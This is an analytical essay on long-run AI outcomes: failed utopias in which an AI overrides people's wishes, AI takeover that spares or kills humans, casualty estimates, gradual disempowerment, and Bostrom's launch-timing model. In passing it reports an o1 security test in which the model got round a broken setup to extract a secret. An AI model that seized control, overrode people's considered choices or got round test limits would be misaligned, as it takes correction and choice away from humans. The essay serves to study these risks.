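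One reader offered a weirdtopia very close to the story. An AI works out that humanity, if it knew more and thought more clearly, would want men and women to live apart. The result looks much the same as life on Mars in the story, but it follows from people's own considered wishes, whereas the story's AI knows those wishes and overrides them.

A weirdtopia and a failed utopia would be hard to tell apart from inside. A defender of the weirdtopia would say that people's horror will soon wear off, but the AI in the story says the same and may well be right, so how people feel after a month can't show which one they are in. It would help to know whether they could have reached the new arrangement gradually, through argument and experiment, with the option of stopping. Franklin's descendants reached our present society in roughly that way, although many of them could not vote.

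Yudkowsky also warned against treating shock as a good sign, because most possible changes make things worse and few discomforts come from improvement. Saying that people hate a world only because it is new is a poor defence of it, especially when an AI has imposed it.

### A world with nothing left to do

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asked what would give people a purpose in a "solved world", where technology has solved every practical problem, society is fair, and machines do all the useful work. He argued that the problem goes beyond the loss of jobs. Exercise loses much of its point if a pill keeps people fit, and even parents may find that a machine is better at bringing up their children.

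He didn't conclude that life there would be empty. People could still have intense pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also take on artificial purposes, as players do when they accept the rules of a game. Traditions and personal ties could give them reasons to do things that no machine could do for them, such as going to a daughter's wedding because she wants her father there.

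A world whose problems have all been solved isn't a failed utopia merely because people in it lack purpose. Such a world need not be forced on them, and they lack purpose because they got what they asked for. If they miss difficulties, they can create some. It would become a failed utopia if an AI kept solving every problem after people had asked it to leave them a few, as the robots in *With Folded Hands* do.

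The AI in *Failed Utopia #4-2* seems to have anticipated the worry about lack of purpose. It knew from its maker's stories that hard work makes people happy, so it left the men without industry or communications to make them rebuild science for themselves. Stephen's world therefore has plenty of purpose, but he didn't choose this task, and he has it partly because the AI took his family millions of miles away.

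### Flawed realization or modest success?

The story doesn't fit neatly into Bostrom's classification of existential catastrophes. The obvious category for a failed utopia is flawed realization, in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. In the story, though, only the AI had anything like mature technology. The AI is gone, and the men on Mars have no factories. Their situation isn't permanent stagnation either, because nothing prevents them from rebuilding.

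The story as written is better described as a modest success reached by a terrible route. Humanity has survived a superintelligence with the wrong goal. It now lives on at least two worlds, nobody dies of old age, and everyone has learned what a badly specified wish can do. One commenter thought these people were more likely to end up with a good interstellar civilisation than we are. This assumes that the "guards in the air", which prevent killing and which the AI left running, don't also block whatever people try to build next. Yudkowsky did not consider the scenario likely. He thought most programmers this careless would kill everybody.

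Without the shutdown rule, the AI would go on making people happier forever, against their wishes if necessary. The flaw would be irremediable because nobody could correct the AI. Whether the flaw would also be dismal depends on the theory of value. A hedonist might be content, but anyone who gives real weight to truth, loyalty or self-government would probably call the outcome a flawed realization. The same goes for common-sense utopia, the happy and free world that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, if an AI forced it on people and allowed no changes.

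Ord's kinds of dystopia are harder to apply because they depend on how many inhabitants want the world they live in. When Stephen wakes up, the world looks like an enforced dystopia, since the AI imposes it and nearly every human rejects it. A week later the planets and the rules are the same, but the AI has gone and most people may be happy to stay, so it looks like a desired dystopia. If the world still has a great deal of value and people can still change it, it isn't a dystopia in Ord's sense.

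If the AI had stayed, "enforced" would be the better label even after everyone had come to accept their new world, because the AI would maintain it whether they wanted it or not. In a desired dystopia, people would maintain the world themselves. A survey could not detect this difference while the inhabitants were content. It would become apparent only when some of them changed their minds and asked to go home.

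## Human survival without human control

An AI could leave people alive even if it cared little about them. Suppose one takes over the world in pursuit of goals almost unrelated to humans, then spreads to other stars. It keeps nearly all the matter and energy it can reach, but leaves people on Earth enough to live on, perhaps in comfort. They still farm, marry and argue about politics, but nothing they decide affects anything beyond Earth. This outcome differs from a failed utopia, in which the AI arranges the world around people's happiness.

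A reader's comment on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) gives an example of goals that could lead to this. The AI loses 1 point for each living human it kills, and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses and 10 for each star humans use. Killing eight billion people would lose it 8 billion points, so it spares them even if it has to give up the whole solar system. But it doesn't let them have any other star, because it would get 990 fewer points for each one. The reader thought an AI was very unlikely to end up with such goals.

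As with the caretaker world, people would call this future a success if they care most about survival and a failure if they care most about control, since it involves lasting disempowerment. But here the AI also uses the other galaxies, so the total value depends mostly on what it does with them. If that is worthless, this future belongs in one of Soares's two Meh bins.

People disagree about how much human survival matters if humanity loses most of the universe. In the comments on his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares wrote that he had hardly thought about whether humanity might get a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo, because it mattered so little compared with the rest of the universe. A commenter replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about distant galaxies. The commenter compared telling people that everyone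 will die, when one really expects them to lose the galaxies, to telling them that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone on Earth. Soares agreed that he shouldn't say "die" if he meant "be confined to the solar system", but he thought confinement unlikely. He also doubted that people would care so little about the galaxies if they reflected on it.

### How little it would take

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts. Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that this is only a fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth, and that Earth catches less than half a billionth of the Sun's output.

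To compare this with everything an AI could reach, suppose a billion galaxies are within range, each with a hundred billion stars like the Sun, for a total of 10²⁰ stars. The true number is uncertain, but even a large error would not change the conclusion.

| What humanity keeps | Share of the Sun's output | Share of 10²⁰ stars |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to run eight billion bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
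| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The solar system | 1 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| One galaxy | 10¹¹ | 10⁻⁹ |

A comfortable life takes more energy than keeping a body alive. But even if everyone used a thousand times the energy their body needs, humanity would need only about half a percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The AI's bigger loss would probably come from delay. Industry that grows as fast as possible would ruin the climate, so an AI that wanted people to live would have to slow down or build them shelters first. Meanwhile, galaxies would move out of its reach. If the reachable universe shrank at a steady rate and disappeared after ten billion years, the AI would lose about one part in 120 billion of it by waiting a month.

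On the total view, if humanity keeps only the solar system and the AI does nothing worthwhile with the rest, humanity loses all but 10⁻²⁰ of the possible value. Even if it kept a whole galaxy, it would lose 99.9999999% of the possible value. On a view that puts a low upper limit on value, the loss could be much smaller.

### Would an indifferent AI leave us alone?

In his post, Soares argued that an AI that doesn't care about humanity at all would still have uses for the things that keep us alive. It could burn plants and animals for energy as well as collect sunlight. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. And people who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first.

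*The Problem* (2025), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that self-replicating factories could give off enough heat and pollution to make the Earth uninhabitable within months, even if the AI didn't consider people a threat.

In response to the point about rivals, one commenter on Soares's post argued that an AI wouldn't need to kill anyone to be safe, because it could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using about as many resources as it takes to feed that person. This seems right for an AI with some reason to spend resources on guards, but an AI without one would choose whichever option used the fewest resources, even if the difference were tiny.

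Yudkowsky argued that an AI might not spare humanity even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. To let sunlight reach Earth, an AI would have to leave a gap in its Dyson sphere and give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune was $77. Arnault could easily send a stranger that much, but no stranger should count on it.

Could people pay for their sunlight instead? Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia trades 30 extra buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

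The calculation assumes that both countries will continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was no longer worth what their hay cost, and many went to glue factories. People would be in the same position if an AI could make more from the sunlight they use than they could. Soares added that a capable enough AI could take its human trading partners apart and build better ones from the same atoms.

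### An AI with many desires

All of this assumes that the AI will try to get as much as it can. A reader of Aaronson and Barak's post on the five worlds doubted this. He thought most simple goals would not require whole galaxies. He also thought that humans want to expand because natural selection shaped them to reproduce, and that nobody trains an AI that way.

Yudkowsky's comment on the same post helps explain why he was not reassured. He argued that a few insatiable desires among thousands would be enough to use up the nearby galaxies, and he compared such an AI with himself. He would like to fill the galaxies with happy, curious, affectionate beings who never do the same thing for ever. He has many desires, but none is for paperclips, so their number would not help a paperclip maximizer.

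To illustrate with invented numbers, if an AI has a hundred independent desires, each with a 5% chance of being impossible to satisfy fully, the chance that all of them can be fully satisfied is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But if each desire also has a 1% chance of being about keeping living people alive, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. Having many desires therefore makes an AI more likely to want everything it can get, but also more likely to want to keep people alive.

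Barak's answer, that an AI unsure of the distant future should conserve other species, doesn't depend on any such desire. He compared the AI to Harvard, which has to manage its endowment carefully because it plans to last for centuries. But his argument relies on people being useful, so it fails if the AI can build something more useful. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), applies this objection to a plan from Elon Musk's company xAI. The company hopes that an AI that cares about truth and curiosity will value people, because they discover truths and are interesting. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would find better sources of both truth and interest.

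A company might also try to build an AI with very modest goals. Yudkowsky expected that its makers would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one, and that even a lazy AI might build hard-working servants. He pointed to a security test of OpenAI's o1 in which the program the model had to break into had failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test, started a new copy of the program and made it print the secret. This shows persistence on an assigned task, but a model that persistent may still have no goals that require vast resources.

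### A small amount of kindness

In his reply to Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of its account of an indifferent AI but doubted that an AI would be that indifferent. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. If the gain is that small, even a very weak preference about humans would determine whether the AI killed them.

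Christiano saw many ways in which an AI might come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it, and no convincing argument that it certainly wouldn't. He observed that people willingly spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's income, or about $100 a year, on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, and honouring gods they don't believe in.

Another commenter suggested that an AI trained on human culture might respect the boundaries of other beings without being fond of humans. It would not want to create people, but it would avoid trampling on those who already existed. It would treat intelligent octopuses the same way.

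Christiano also mentioned outside incentives. Aliens might offer the AI something in exchange for keeping us alive. Or a civilisation that had survived its own AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward those that are kind. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to spare people. Deals of this kind, between parties who can only guess at each other's behaviour, are called acausal trade. Soares thought it plausible that an AI would save copies of our brains to sell to aliens, but he didn't think people had this in mind when they asked why an AI would kill them.

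His main disagreement was about how hard it is to make an AI care even slightly. He thought it was almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give the reason. Suppose an AI picks up millions of preferences from its training, including one for "free people getting what they want", and spends a billionth of the universe on it. There are many ways to satisfy that preference:

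- It grants every wish, and humanity lasts until somebody wishes for its destruction.
- It governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms.
- It copies everyone's brain into a simulation and leaves them to it, and whoever masters the simulation first becomes dictator until the stars go out.

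They call these illustrations, not predictions. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might also change us to satisfy its other preferences, just as people who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive. Soares doesn't count an improved copy of humanity as survival. According to *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from the same supplement, it would also be horrible if an AI kept us as historical relics. Something close to this happens to the people in Tegmark's zookeeper scenario.

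The list gives good reason not to expect a pleasant life from a slightly caring AI, but weaker reason to expect death, because people survive in several of the examples. An AI also needs much less understanding to leave people alone than to give them what they want. In 2024 the forum post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* described the dispute as unresolved and called for a more explicit debate.

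### How many people would die?

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood notes, estimated how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. In that case, he expected about half of the people now alive to die on average, and put the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He counted someone as dead if an AI changed them against their will into a very different person.

Most of his reasoning is about industrial growth, which would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. He thought there was about an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive, of the kinds Christiano described. But a slight motive might not be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to wait a month, or be in a race in which none of them could risk slowing down. Or they might never get around to it, as people often neglect things they would mildly like to do, even when those things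 take little effort. He gave such failures a 20% chance, so the probability that a slight motive exists and is enough is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. He also thought there was perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which improves the odds a little.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, including in extinction |
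| AIs that want to kill or alter people | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction |
| The takeover itself, if growth does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

Greenblatt combined these into a 25% chance of extinction. If humanity survived, he expected about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51. He also expected weaker AIs to kill more people in a takeover. Christiano thought war between AIs was the most likely cause of human extinction, since a few days' advantage could decide which AIs got the resources.

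The reader who invented the points for stars and people accepted the argument's structure but gave only a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12% reduces the 0.68 to about 0.1. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from this one probability, which nobody knows how to measure.

Another reader expected either few deaths or nearly total extermination. The reader argued that people would resist if the oceans were boiling, and that an AI that had to fight them would have a reason to kill them all. Defences also tend to fail all at once, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals. The reader compared this to plane crashes, which usually kill either almost everyone aboard or almost no one, and expected about 89% of people to die if AIs took over.

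MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act soon and forcefully. They are estimating the overall danger, while Greenblatt's figure applies only if a takeover happens, so the gap between them is wider than it looks. In the comments on Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%. He didn't think moderate differences in this estimate should affect what anyone does, because a takeover would leave the survivors disempowered either way.

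### Losing control slowly

Humanity could also lose control without any AI seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that step-by-step progress in AI could erode people's influence over the main systems of society until the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. They don't assume a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI. For example, a government today depends on workers who pay taxes and soldiers who obey orders, so it has reasons to keep them fairly content. If machines do the work and the fighting, those reasons weaken, even if every official means well.

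Humans who survive without control may not live comfortably. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over paid work until people can no longer afford the basic things they need to survive. Much of the remedy would therefore be to manage how AI spreads through society and make sure that people's needs are met.

In Kasirzadeh's terms, a takeover by a superintelligence is a decisive risk, because it depends on someone having central control over the means of destruction. Gradual disempowerment builds up like an accumulative risk, but it doesn't need a final shock, so power could pass from people to machines without any sudden collapse.

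Vredenburgh explained why the precautionary principle may not prevent such a build-up. Under this principle, governments should avoid policies that carry a serious enough chance of very great harm. But each decision to use one more AI system adds only a little risk and often brings a clear benefit, so the principle would allow it. If each of a thousand such decisions carries a 0.05% chance of a permanent loss of control, together they carry a chance of about 39% (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). The principle doesn't specify whether governments should judge the decisions one by one or together.

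*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment might turn voters against AI while their votes still counted. But to interrupt progress, a backlash would have to come early enough and in every country that mattered.

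The gradual route is hard to place in a classification based on an AI's goals, because people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. A bank's AI might make loans, a ministry's AI might draft rules, and a newspaper's AI might write whatever people will read. None of them would be unfriendly in Yudkowsky's sense, and nobody's alignment work would have failed. Yet after fifty years the banks, ministries and newspapers could mainly serve one another, and people could be unable to change them.

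Classes based on end states work better here than classes based on goals. The outcome is disempowerment, and if it is permanent and leaves humanity with only a small part of what it could have had, it is an existential catastrophe, regardless of its cause. Comparing the whole system to an agent with an unfriendly goal, such as growth, may be useful, but it stretches the classification, because nobody built the system and it has no goal that anyone could correct.

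### Could the AIs' own lives make up the loss?

The AIs that own the other galaxies may have lives worth living, though the estimate so far gives those galaxies no value. If the AIs' civilisation were a tenth as good per galaxy as the one people would have built, this future would achieve about 10% of its potential value, and what happened on Earth would hardly change that figure.

In 2018 Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. According to *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI*, he used a thought experiment about simulated civilisations to consider which might be good successors to humanity. He distinguished this from asking whether an AI is a moral patient, a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. The questions are related but can have different answers. For example, it would be wrong to torment a conscious AI that liked nothing but counting grains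 of sand, but that AI might still be a terrible successor to humanity.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) argues that people underrate such futures because they picture a paperclip maximizer, or a mind with random desires. That picture may well be wrong for systems trained on human writing. But AIs with humanlike desires could still lack conscious experience, or be conscious and miserable. Some critics also think the argument is partly about what "unaligned" means, because an AI whose civilisation we would be glad to see must already share many of our values.

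Christiano still thought people should strongly prefer an aligned AI, even if they knew how to build an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. With an aligned AI, they can still choose to hand over the future later. If the reachable universe disappears over ten billion years, as assumed earlier, taking a thousand years to decide would lose only one part in ten million of it. The argument is weaker if the people in control would never hand anything over, or would use the thousand years to lock in their own mistakes.

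A more recent essay from Forethought argues for eventually handing much of the future to AIs that pursue what is good. Some worry that the result would be alien to us. The essay replies that human values will change a great deal anyway, and that a future under human control will probably also fall far short of the best. It suggests a deal like the one in *Stratified Utopia*, with present human values governing nearby space and AIs governing the distant regions. Territory would be divided almost as it would be in the world where an indifferent AI took everything except the Earth, but people would have agreed to the division and had time to find out what the AIs meant to do with their share.

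## No advanced AI as an outcome

Humanity might also avoid failed utopias and takeovers by never building an AI powerful enough to cause them. One of the five worlds, AI-Fizzle, describes this future, and two of the survival stories depend on it. "No AI" can mean at least four different outcomes.

### Four meanings of "no AI"

Superintelligence may turn out to be infeasible, in which case nobody would have to forbid it, and people could go on improving medicine, spacecraft and weaker AI. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) argues that we lack good reason to think we are close to a superintelligence that could solve humanity's major problems. It criticises making climate change worse now in the hope that such an AI will fix it later. The argument is about how close we are, so it gives little reason to think that nobody will ever build one.

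Governments might ban superintelligence permanently. The ban would have to hold in every country and every later generation, so someone would have to keep monitoring laboratories and computing centres. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, the 2022 essay that introduced the seven bins, Soares saw no plausible way for humanity to permanently stop itself from building superintelligence. If it did, he would suspect a permanent dictatorship opposed to changing human nature.

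Civilisation may collapse before anyone develops advanced AI, for example in a nuclear war. No one will then develop it unless the survivors rebuild, in which case their descendants will again have to choose whether to do so.

People may instead only delay superintelligence. Vinding explains that the main motive for a pause is to let work on safety and governance catch up with AI's abilities. A delay is not an end state, because it leaves open what comes after it. A thirty-year pause would change the odds of each outcome, but humanity could still end up with anything from a eutopia to a universe of paperclips.

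However, a delay can become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Even people who stick to their plans might delay forever if each generation of leaders is healthy enough to gain from waiting a few more decades, and is then replaced by new leaders with the same interests. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about a single international body with the power to keep postponing.

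### Soares's odds without superintelligence

Soares estimated how well the future would go if humans never built advanced AI or greatly increased their own intelligence. He thought this scenario so unrealistic that he imagined we live in a simulation whose operator keeps blocking both technologies. He gave one set of odds overall and another assuming that neither aliens nor AIs built by aliens ever overpower us.

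| Bin | Overall odds | As a percentage | Odds without interference | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 1 | 3% | 10 | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | 5 | 15% | 50 | 68% |
| Pretty Good | 7 | 21% | 2 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | 5 | 15% | 5 | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | 14 | 42% | 5 | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | 1 | 3% | 1 | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | ~0 | under 0.5% | ~0 | under 0.5% |

Soares gave humans an 82% chance of some kind of utopia if nothing interfered with them. He expected them to do slowly, and in enormous numbers, much of what a superintelligence would do quickly. But he assumed that groups could always leave and start again elsewhere when old institutions failed. Without that freedom, he saw a big chance that humanity would get stuck in a bad state and never make much use of the stars. The odds of utopia should therefore be worse under a ban on advanced AI enforced by a government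 that lets nobody leave.

The overall chance of utopia is only 18%, and aliens account for almost all of the difference. Soares gave a 50% chance that evolved aliens eventually overpower us, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that we keep our part of the universe. Combining these with his odds for each case reproduces his overall figures to within about one percentage point. For Unconscious Meh, for example, the sum is

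0.5 × 27% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.2 × 7% ≈ 42%

### How strong is the case for aliens?

Soares took humanity's apparently early arrival as weak to moderate evidence that intelligent life is common. If intelligent life is extremely rare, we should expect to find ourselves at a random point among the times when life is possible. If it is common, expanding civilisations will eventually take all the resources, so new species can arise only early on. Humanity does seem early, perhaps within a billion years or so of when life first became possible.

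Soares also inferred that the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light years away, since closer ones would have had time to reach us and use up the Earth. *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* (Vinding, 2023) questions that kind of inference. Aliens might be nearby but hard to see, for instance because they want to gather information. If so, Soares could be wrong about the distance and still be right that aliens exist.

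Weak to moderate evidence from a single planet is not enough to support an 80% chance of defeat. With the same mix of aliens and alien-built AIs, lowering that chance to 50% would raise the chance of utopia to about 42%, and lowering it to 20% would raise it to about 66%. The estimate therefore depends more on assumptions about aliens than on whether people can live well without superintelligence.

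Soares's other assumption, that humans would lose to superintelligent aliens, is more convincing. But at such distances, the aliens might take tens of millions of years to arrive. People who care mainly about the next few thousand generations could therefore ignore them.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom would classify a ban that kept humanity from ever reaching technological maturity as permanent stagnation, and therefore as an existential catastrophe, even if it killed nobody. The reasoning goes back to his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", which argues that the unused energy of stars could support enormous numbers of good lives. If those lives count, a civilisation that never leaves home loses nearly everything it could have had, even if life there is good.

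Bostrom later summarised the essay as showing that even very long delays can still be best if they lower existential risk, at least from an impersonal point of view, which counts possible future people. Suppose again that the reachable universe shrinks steadily and disappears after ten billion years. If waiting raises the chance of a good future from 80% to 81%, it is worth waiting up to about 120 million years. A permanent ban, by contrast, could mean losing all of the reachable universe.

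Other dangers limit how long it makes sense to wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk of deploying superintelligence against the risks that build up without it, and was surprised how easily accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. If civilisation had, for example, a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year, it would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. Unless people also reduce other dangers, a permanent ban on AI will probably end in collapse.

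People who put no weight on lives that never begin can reject this argument. The view that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing, medicine or war because it could end humanity comes from "Astronomical Waste", according to *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*. Rejecting that view removes the main reason to call a comfortable, permanent ban a catastrophe, but also the main reason to think extinction is much worse than the deaths it involves, so it can make people more willing to take risks with AI.

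People who fear suffering have a different objection. Gloor's main fear was that a powerful AI would turn even a small part of a galaxy's resources into suffering. He was less worried that humanity would fail to build a flourishing civilisation among the stars. People in control of a superintelligence could also cause such suffering. One of his examples is an AI that gives every living human, including psychopaths, a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions. People with this view may therefore be relieved if a galaxy goes unused.

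But people could still settle space without superintelligence. In Soares's better case, ordinary humans settle many stars and take their cruelty and mental illness with them. Gloor's fear is a reason to prevent space settlement, which a ban on AI alone would not do.

The argument also depends on whether aliens might use the galaxies that we don't. *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* points out that human extinction is a smaller loss if morally valuable aliens exist, so people who care about total value should be more willing to gamble. But if aliens will eventually make something good of most galaxies, a permanent ban on advanced AI also loses less than "Astronomical Waste" suggests, as does a failed AI.

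### Bostrom's calculation for people alive now

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, leaving out future generations, digital minds and aliens. About 170,000 existing people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching the AI immediately kills everyone. Launching increases average life expectancy if

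(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life. The limit is then

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If superintelligence added only 20 years and life were no better, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait while research makes AI safer. Let *p*(*t*) be the risk if they launch after *t* years. The average person can then expect to live for another

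(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)) / *m*₁

years. The first part counts the years people live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the long life that follows.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and research cuts it by a tenth each year. The best time to launch is after 9.4 years:

| Launch | Share who die while waiting | Risk at launch | Average years of life left |
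|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0% | 50% | 700 |
| After 9.4 years | 21% | 19% | 910 |
| After 30 years | 53% | 2% | 668 |
| Never | Everyone, in the end | None | 40 |

After 9.4 years, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. During that year, about 2.5% of people would die, and each would have had an 81% chance of a much longer life. The two effects nearly cancel out, so waiting longer stops being worthwhile.

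The 97% limit depends heavily on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, most of the 1,400 years count for little, and the limit falls to about 44%. If the risk is 50% and no research can reduce it, never launching is then the best choice in the model.

Bostrom also models the case where safety research goes fastest once there is a working system to study. In many versions of the model, the best choice is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He lists ways a badly designed pause could backfire, such as moving development into secret military projects. He stresses that the calculations don't by themselves support any particular policy.

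### Criticism of the calculation

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper considers only existing people and mostly measures their wellbeing rather than what they want. Many people care about future generations, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to a thousand. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

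In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, *Gradual Disempowerment*'s lead author, Jan Kulveit, made a similar point about the surgery comparison. He argued that a patient decides whether to have an operation, but here the decision is made for the patient, using a calculation that ignores other things the patient cares about. Bostrom replied that a patient may still want an analysis of the risks before deciding. He said the paper covers one part of ethics and does not give his overall view.

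This defence seems fair, but the surgery comparison is misleading in another way. A patient who refuses surgery and dies usually leaves other people behind, whereas a failed launch kills the patient's children too. Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, thought that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and that humanity might have died out long ago if they had.

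The model also largely leaves out the possibility of living longer without superintelligence. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom models eight scenarios for safety progress but never estimates the chance that ordinary biotechnology will defeat ageing. Bostrom does test what would happen if death rates fell sharply before launch. In one case with a 50% initial risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. He agreed in the comments that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait.

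Perhaps the most serious omission is outcomes worse than death. The commenter cousin_it thought near misses would often lead to them, especially if powerful people aligned an AI to themselves and used it to dominate everyone else forever. Another reader replied that machines would remove the economic reason for servitude, but not the danger of sadism.

The simple model can include this. Suppose launching has a 79% chance of success, a 20% chance of killing everyone and a 1% chance of tormenting everyone for 1,400 years. If a year of torment is as bad as *k* good years are good, launching is better than never launching only if

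0.79 × 1,400 − 0.01 × 1,400 × *k* > 40

This requires *k* to be less than about 76. Anyone who would not accept one year of torment in exchange for 76 good years should therefore reject the launch, even though it raises average life expectancy from 40 years to more than 1,100.

### Would a near miss or a failed utopia be better?

People who agree that all three outcomes fall short of what AI could offer may still rank them differently. Suppose they take these forms:

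- **No AI:** a ban lasts a billion years. Ten billion people at a time live ordinary lives on Earth and never leave the solar system.
- **Near miss:** an AI kills everyone now alive and fills the galaxies with new minds. A fifth of them are miserable and the rest are happy.
- **Failed utopia:** the AI in Stephen's story never shuts down. It keeps everyone healthy and mostly happy in the solar system for a billion years, but apart from their old families.

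Here is how three views would rank them, if misery and happiness of the same strength count equally:

| View | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total value | Near miss | Failed utopia | No AI |
| Avoid suffering first | Failed utopia | No AI | Near miss |
| Protect people now living | Failed utopia | No AI | Near miss |

The total view ranks the near miss first because four-fifths of an astronomical number of minds are happy. But if misery counts more than four times as much as happiness, the near miss has negative value and drops to last place. MacAskill tentatively weights misery four to ten times as heavily as happiness, which would make the near miss's value zero or negative. The no-AI outcome could also move up the ranking. If the ban let people settle the galaxies and live well there, this outcome would be worth vastly more than a failed utopia confined to one solar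 system.

Someone whose priority is reducing suffering prefers the failed utopia because it ends disease and violence, which would continue for a billion years under the ban. That preference reverses if the AI spreads its arrangement to 10²⁰ stars. With ten billion people at each star and only one in a million of them miserable, 10²⁴ people would be miserable at any time, far more than Earth's entire population under the ban.

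On this view, a small near miss can even be better than no AI. Suppose an AI torments ten billion people for ten years, then kills them and leaves the universe empty, for a total of 10¹¹ years of torment. Under the ban, if one person in a thousand suffers as badly at any given time, the total after a billion years is 10¹⁶ years. If only total suffering counts, the AI outcome is better. Many people who give suffering priority would probably reject that conclusion, but they would need another principle to explain why, such as a right not to be tortured.

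By Bostrom's figures, people now living would be better off in the failed utopia than with no advanced AI, as long as each year there is worth at least a thirty-fifth of a year now. If they discount the future by 3% a year, each year there has to be worth about 56% of a year now. Stephen might well rate a life without his wife and daughter lower than that, and would then prefer no AI. Anyone who thinks that protecting people includes respecting their refusal would also prefer no AI.

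The ranking can also differ within a family. Suppose a grandfather expects to live eight more years and his granddaughter sixty. Both discount the future by 3% and think a year in Stephen's world would be worth 40% of a year now. If the yearly risk of death is constant, as the model assumes, the grandfather should accept Stephen's world if a year there is worth more than about 20% of a year now, while the granddaughter should require about 66%, so he would choose the failed utopia and she would choose no AI.
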